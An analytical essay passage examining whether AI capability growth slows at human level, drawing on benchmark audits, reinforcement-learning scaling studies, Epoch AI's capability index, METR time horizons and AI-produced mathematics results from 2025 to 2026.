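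SWE-bench Verified has a different fault. It consists of 500 real bugs in published software, and a model passes if its repair passes automatic checks. Programmers wrote those checks to go with their own repairs, so the human repairs always pass. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had checks that reject correct repairs, for instance because the checks require details of the programmers' repair that the bug description doesn't mention.

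That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a perfect programmer working only from the problem descriptions would score about 84%. Models were scoring about 80% at the time, so faulty checks could have accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap. A score well above 84% would not be reliable evidence of ability either, because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that reproduces the original repair can pass checks whose requirements can't be worked out from the problem description. OpenAI stopped treating the test as a measure of coding ability, and in September Epoch AI rated it "Flawed".

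Humanity's Last Exam may have a similar problem. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects, keeping only questions that leading models had failed. This filter makes the exam hard, but it also favours questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of them. The simple formula gives a ceiling of around 71% on those subjects.

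The exam has no human baseline to compare with Gemini's 44%. A specialist might do very well in one subject, but nobody knows enough to answer the questions in every subject, and a team of a hundred specialists would give a different baseline from any one of them. Even an accurate curve of exam scores could not show whether models improve more slowly near human level, except perhaps in one subject at a time.

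### Where models are still behind

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of models scoring below people, though that may soon change. It replaces the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in September.

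The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, which is the same for every company. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long game. The lower score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models, and it is well below what people score. The higher score suggests that much of the gap with people comes from how the model keeps track of a long game, and that better software around the model can close it.

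A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 means solving every game in about as few moves as people need, so the scale ends at human level by design. Scores will have to flatten there, as they did on ImageNet, whether or not the models keep improving. Testing for further improvement will require a different kind of measurement, such as open research problems or tasks of increasing length.

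## Reinforcement learning curves and their fitted ceilings

OpenAI's o1 outscored the experts on GPQA Diamond after large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). RL has its own scaling curves, and researchers often fit them with a formula that includes a ceiling. Whether that ceiling is direct evidence that abilities level off depends on what sets it.

### Training on checked answers

In RL with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's work by comparing its final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running its code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's earlier finetuning of GPT-3 relied on people's judgements of its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes verifiable rewards as an improvement because they don't require this human feedback. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*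 (2026), automatic checking is one reason RL became central to reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

A common version of the method has the model write a group of solutions to the same problem, then gives each solution an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions are correct. Each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the correct ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one solution is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

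Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a solution by checking whether it is correct, not by comparing it with one that a person wrote. An unusual but valid proof therefore gets the same reward as the textbook one, whereas pre-training penalises a model for predicting that proof if the person wrote something else. People still influence the result, because they choose the problems and the model is first pre-trained on human text.

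David Silver, the lead author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on RL, expect learning of this general kind to take AI past human level, through agents that learn mostly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) credit human data with making language models very general, but write that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). Their essay follows Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarizes the lesson as the claim that the biggest advances came from machines with a lot of compute and little built-in knowledge, not from human insight.

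Unlike a fixed collection of text, experience gets better as the agent does. AlphaGo Zero showed how far this can go in a board game. But a language model's experience consists of its own attempts, which it learned to make by imitating people. Silver and Sutton's case depends on how far training can move a model from that starting point.

### A formula with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to study how RL improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

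pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the invented example below, the pass rate starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60% and C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate if B = 1 | Pass rate if B = 2 |
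|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 45% | 45% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 54% |
| 8,000 | 54% | 58% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 59.5% |

Well past the midpoint, the distance to the ceiling shrinks roughly as C^(−B), much as excess loss shrinks towards the floor in pre-training. Each doubling of compute then removes about half of the remaining distance if B is 1, and about three-quarters if B is 2.

In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate on them every 100 training steps, with 16 attempts per problem. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours followed it closely. A forecast for Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, was also accurate when they extended it from 16,000 to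 45,000 GPU-hours.

These forecasts are good, but they cover only a doubling or tripling of compute, whereas Marin forecast a pre-training loss using 300 times less compute than the final run.

The ceiling is also less certain than the formula implies. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both the same sigmoid and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling, to RL runs on Qwen3-14B, an open model. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so the trend has to flatten eventually, but an early fit may not show where.

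### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed parts of the training recipe and compared the fitted curves.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Newer loss functions in place of one called DAPO | Rises by a large margin | Also faster in a later test of one of them |
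| Longer solutions, from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Rises | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Rises | Slower at first |
| Larger model (Scout) | Rises a great deal | Beats the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Less idle time between generating and training | About the same | Much faster |

The first row is the most revealing. One program generates the solutions and another trains the model on them, and rounding makes them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch, and reducing it raised the ceiling by nine percentage points without any change to the problems or the training text.

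The effect of a change also depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time. These reversals mostly changed the speed and hardly moved the ceilings. Going back to DAPO, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. Under ScaleRL, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model, although it still helped Scout.

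ScaleRL's fitted ceiling is 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 between repeated runs. It estimates how often this model would solve held-out problems of this kind if training with this recipe continued indefinitely. The fit doesn't use a human score, and nothing else in these experiments ties the ceiling to human performance. The best mathematicians might do much better than 61% on the same problems. Longer solutions, a larger network and better rounding all raise the ceiling, while human performance stays the same.

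Because people supplied the test's problems and answers, even a 100% pass rate would only show that the model can solve problems with known answers. Errors in the answer key could also lower the ceiling. More seriously, the model's starting point may set a limit, because RL can reinforce only solutions that the model sometimes produces.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this possibility by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem:

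pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical example, a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the easier one on 20% of attempts and the harder one on 2%. After RL, it solves the easier one on 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts at each problem | Average pass@k before RL | Average pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 50% |
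| 256 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

RL has made this model four times as likely to answer correctly on a single attempt, but has also narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

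| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with RL solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made correct reasoning easier to sample without adding new reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's solutions did better than its base model no matter how many attempts both were given.

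Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems and, for most of them, found at least one with valid reasoning. The pattern also held in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is almost impossible.

The short training runs are a bigger weakness. Between steps 150 and 450, the one-attempt score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, so the model was mostly getting better at the problems it practised. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. The usual reply is the ProRL project, also from 2025. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that were beyond the base model.

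Results from 2026 support parts of both positions. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts on the tests. Most often, RL raised the one-attempt score and lowered the score over 1,024 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming problems, adding code to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change.

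Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used before and after RL, using 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method that did not appear in any of the original model's 16. In one programming question, all the original model's solutions compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's solutions used a faster binary search.

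A method missing from 16 samples might still appear in 16,000, so its absence from the smaller set doesn't prove that RL created it. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses its existing methods can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves in a fixed number of attempts. For example, a model that finds the right method once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving the problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL raises the rate to one in 100, the model will almost certainly solve it within 1,024 attempts, even though it has no new method.

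Problems that the model never solves are harder to learn from, because every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by having a teacher write worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the edge of the model's ability, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then applied RL. Across five models, the average score over 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than before training, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This is the largest gain of the three studies on that measure, but RL doesn't account for all of it, because the teacher supplied the missing ideas. A model already better than any available teacher, human or machine, would need another source for such ideas.

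The dispute does little to settle the human-level question, because even if RL only makes existing skills more reliable, it could produce results that no person has achieved, as long as they can be built from steps the model already takes. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time. Before RL, the model could already do every step, but it would almost certainly have failed a test with 256 or 1,024 attempts, so the whole proof would have seemed beyond its ability.

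### What each gain costs

RL could have no ceiling at human level and still require too much compute to take models much further. In October 2025, Ord estimated how much it would require, using charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and its successor, o3. On AIME problems, giving a model 100 times as much compute when answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The line for RL training compute was half as steep, so the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much.

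To compare this with pre-training, Ord used estimates from Jones and Epoch AI of how much extra thinking can replace a larger training run.

| Where the extra compute goes | To raise the AIME score from 20% to 80% | To match the jump between two GPT generations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No estimate | 100 times |
| Longer thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| RL | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

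The last column is much less certain than the middle one because it multiplies several rough conversion rates. Still, there is good reason to expect RL to be inefficient, because pre-training gives the model something to learn from at every token, while RL may give it a single reward after thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

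Developers could nevertheless scale up RL at first without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. At that level, ten times as much RL adds about a third to total training compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Grok 4 had apparently reached that point, according to a chart from its developer, xAI. Ord thought developers might get one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further gains from RL required much more compute. They could still let models think for longer, but that would take extra compute every time someone used the model.

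Some critics pointed out that xAI's chart had no numbers. A defender of Ord replied that the exact figures hardly matter, because nobody could afford another millionfold increase. Other critics expected AI companies to find more efficient methods, since they have so much to gain. The defender answered that nobody can predict when they will find them, so such discoveries are a poor basis for extending a trend.

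The objection that RL's efficiency depends on the recipe seems stronger. If Ord's rule for AIME scores followed the sigmoid, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%, B would be about 0.3. ScaleRL's B is about 2, so going from a fifth to four-fifths of the total gain takes only about four times the compute. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ScaleRL's curve describes one model approaching a ceiling of 0.61 on problems like those it was trained on. But they show that it is risky to treat the slope of OpenAI's early charts as a property of RL in general.

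Progress in mathematics has continued since Ord's estimate. Models solved hardly any of FrontierMath Tier 4 in mid-2025, but GPT-6 Astra had saturated it by September 2026. That is a very large gain for a period when RL improvements that took little compute were supposed to be running out, although Ord had allowed for one more jump. It isn't clear from the scores how much of the gain came from RL, so they can't be used to determine whether his exchange rate was wrong or developers found improvements elsewhere.

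### Where the slowdown would fall

Ord's estimate quantifies his earlier suggestion that progress might continue past human level at a slower pace. But the slower pace comes from the training method, and it applies both below and above human level. On the chart he used for o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% at a roughly steady rate for each tenfold increase in RL compute. If RL is slower than pre-training, the curve should bend when developers start to rely on RL, whatever level the model has reached. On GPQA Diamond, developers began relying on RL while models were still well below the experts.

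A slowdown at human level is more plausible for skills that a program can't check. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics problems always improved mathematics, but its effects on other skills were unpredictable. Qwen and Gemma trained on the same problems, yet their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. Adding code to Qwen's training improved its programming but not all of its other skills. These were medium-sized models with short training runs, and larger ones may transfer skills better. If they don't, skills that a program can't check will depend mainly on imitation, and Ord still sees no clear route past the best humans for those skills.

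## Capability measures that extend past human performance

A slowdown above human level can only appear on a measure with room for scores above that level. Most exams have little room because the best specialists already score close to perfect. Researchers have made more room by combining many exams into one scale, measuring the length of the tasks a model can finish, and giving models problems that nobody had solved.

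### Joining tests of different difficulty

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has an ability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. On a test with a steep slope, scores go from very low to nearly perfect within a few index points, so Epoch AI expects such tests to saturate quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, fits only the scores and makes no assumption about how ability grows with time or compute, so the method doesn't build a smooth trend into the result.

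In the invented example below, both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the old and new models have no test in common.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 120 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 140 |
| New | Not taken | 88% | 160 |

The middle model connects the two tests. On the easy test, its odds of a correct answer are 88 to 12, about 7.4 times the old model's even odds. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2, and dividing by the slope gives a gap of 20 points. The same calculation on the hard test puts the new model 20 points above the middle one, and so 40 above the old one. On the easy test, the new model would score about 98%, only ten percentage points more than the middle model, although both steps in ability are the same size. The index thus removes the flattening caused by the 100% limit. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores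 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The values below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, except the last row, which comes from its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The final column is calculated from these values.

| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
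| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

Epoch AI analyzed every leading model up to December 2025 and found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The exact date of the change shouldn't carry much weight, because the method fits a single breakpoint and, as Epoch AI notes, a real acceleration might be more gradual.

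Models passed the experts on GPQA Diamond in September 2024 and the average test-taker on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026. Growth in the index did not slow after either date. However, no single index value represents human level, because experts on one test may correspond to a very different value from experts on another. Some tests are trivial for people and very hard for models, so it is doubtful that people can be placed on this scale at all.

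An index built from human-written tests could still show a plateau at the level of individual experts, because many of the tests require more than any one expert knows. It could not show progress beyond what the test writers can check, so if models stalled at the limit of people's collective knowledge, the index would look much the same as if Epoch AI had run out of hard tests.

Faulty answer keys would also flatten the index. On a test with MMLU's estimated error rate and a slope of 0.1, the formula places a model that answers every question correctly only 27 points above the test's difficulty, and a more capable model would score no higher. Because faulty keys create false plateaus, they can't explain why the index has kept rising. Training on material that resembles the tests could partly explain the rise, since it raises scores more than it raises general ability. The size of an index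 point also depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, and a different curve could stretch or compress the top of the scale.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a measure with a more concrete unit. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of software tasks and then gave the tasks to models, about eight times each. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

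chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In this invented example, h is one hour and b is 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
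|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% |
| 4 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Neither figure is the time the model itself spends working.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

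In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the recent rate, so the correction barely changes the trend.

The 80% horizons are much shorter but have grown at a similar pace. They rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to a chart reproduced in technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that they were doubling every 4.2 months. Naam notes that among the models METR tested, each doubling of the 80% horizon came with a rise of about five ECI points, so a rise of 15 points a year implies a doubling every four months.

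The highest values are very uncertain, because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and the confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks available then. The human times for long tasks are also less certain, since METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

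This scale measures tasks by how long they take people, and it can extend to longer tasks as long as someone can time a person on them or make a decent estimate. But no point on the scale marks human level, because people supply the times for tasks of every length. The horizon can show whether progress is slowing, but not whether models have reached the level of the people METR timed.

Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose close to linearly elsewhere. The tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

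This makes the recent trend more impressive. The horizon rose tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1, mostly within the easy range. It then rose eighteenfold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, in a range where each doubling should have been harder.

In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical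 arguments.

Ord sees no clear route to superhuman performance in these kinds of skill. The result fits his narrower claim, but two tasks are a small sample, and a weakness in 2026 may not last.

### Success on real research work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can score every one of them, none requires working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that because of these features and a small, biased sample of human testers, the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace office workers. That seems too strong a criticism of the trend, because a fixed set of artificial tasks can still measure improvement. But the objection is a serious problem for anyone who reads a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of ordinary work.

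Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. In September 2026 OpenAI published its agents' success rates on real research tasks from January to July, which Naam read as flat. In an essay two months later, he estimated that models complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80% of the time. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on index scores and METR's trend would be 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the well-known forecasts implied.

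OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success roughly doubled on tasks of two to four hours and rose even faster on longer ones, so the company's November update does not appear to show a plateau. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations that fit METR's type of curve through the two reported rates, placing each rate at the midpoint of its task-length range on a logarithmic scale.

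| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam and OpenAI could therefore both be right. Agents now finish many long tasks they used to fail, but they may be little more reliable on short ones. The 80% row is less certain than the 50% row because it extrapolates the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

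Success rates by type of work don't divide neatly between tasks a program can check and tasks it can't. Agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. Task length may explain some of these differences, but automatic tests for code evidently don't make all programming easy for a model.

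These figures can't show what happens past human level, because agents still fail many tasks that OpenAI's researchers can do. They do show that a model can score far above experts on exams and still do much worse than them on workplace tasks.

### Problems nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems can test AI without an answer key written by humans, because nobody has solved them yet. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which vary widely in difficulty. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered the most difficult and interesting. If a person solved any of them, the solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

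A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different software. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one of them in all six attempts, for as little as $47, and proved another in all four. It failed 172 times on the 63 problems it never solved. If the problems that are hard for people were equally hard for models, a set chosen for being hard would probably not include both problems that Astra could solve this cheaply and so many that it never solved.

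The score of 2 out of 68 probably understates what Astra can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The ordinary proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result that the proof relied on.

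Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI. The rise from 2 to 17 is not a scaling curve, because the later solutions came from other models and methods, with no common budget.

OpenAI released those solutions on 6 October 2026 as part of a much larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The model used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. The claims include a proof of the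 Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

Much of this is still unconfirmed. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification. The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the findings.

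A Lean proof makes a logical error very unlikely, but it doesn't show that the result is new or important, or that the formal statement matches the original question. Some of the manuscripts are also nearly unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin.

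Questions about novelty had already arisen in August, when OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This bears on whether AI capabilities have a ceiling at the level of people's collective knowledge. A proof assembled from published ideas is still a new result, but it is more like the combining of known facts that Abreu and colleagues studied than the discovery of a new skill.

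A larger claim followed in November, when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in passing in his newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, in Lean. A remark in a newsletter is not enough to establish a result of that importance.

Even without the doubtful cases, the Erdős solutions that passed Lean's checks went beyond what people had achieved on those problems. They don't show that no person could have solved the problems. The human score on the set was zero because Bloom selected only unsolved problems, and a good mathematician with a free year might have solved some of them.

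### Whether progress slowed after human level

In Ord's milder outcome, AI moves beyond human level under new training methods, but more slowly than before. Mathematics is the best place to look for this slowdown, because models there went from performing below specialists to producing new results in a short time. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. The Erdős disproof came ten months later, and the first verified solutions from Bloom's set came within another four months. This sequence shows no pause near expert level. However, exam problems and open problems have no common unit of difficulty, so nobody can calculate and compare the rates of progress below and above human level.

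The index does have a common unit, and it rose faster after models passed experts on several of its tests. Anthropic's internal records suggest a further acceleration. In a November 2026 study of those records, METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's internal scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change is clear only when the plot includes unreleased models.

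Sources disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research and rules out extra compute as the explanation, but Anthropic removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

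All of these trends plot ability against time, so faster growth in compute could hide a flattening of the scaling curve. If the gain from each tenfold increase in compute halved at human level, but developers began making two such increases a year instead of one, the index would rise at the same rate as before. Better algorithms or a change in training method could hide the flattening in the same way.

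Ord and Yudkowsky disagree about how quickly AI moves through and beyond the human range, so time is the right axis for testing their claims. The record so far counts against a slowdown in mathematics and in the exam subjects that dominate the index. It is much weaker evidence about imitation, because developers began relying on reinforcement learning at about the time models passed the GPQA experts, and nobody has seen how far imitation alone would have gone with the same increase in spending. To find out, a developer would have to train a series of models by imitation only, past the point where they match experts, and publish the compute used for each.

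It is too early to test whether progress slows just above human level on skills that depend on judgement, because models still do worse than people at METR's philosophy task and haven't designed a useful evaluation. If scores on these skills stall just short of skilled people over the next few years while mathematics scores keep improving, that would be good evidence for Ord's narrower claim. The claim would be hard to defend if models pass people on these skills at the pace of the other curves.
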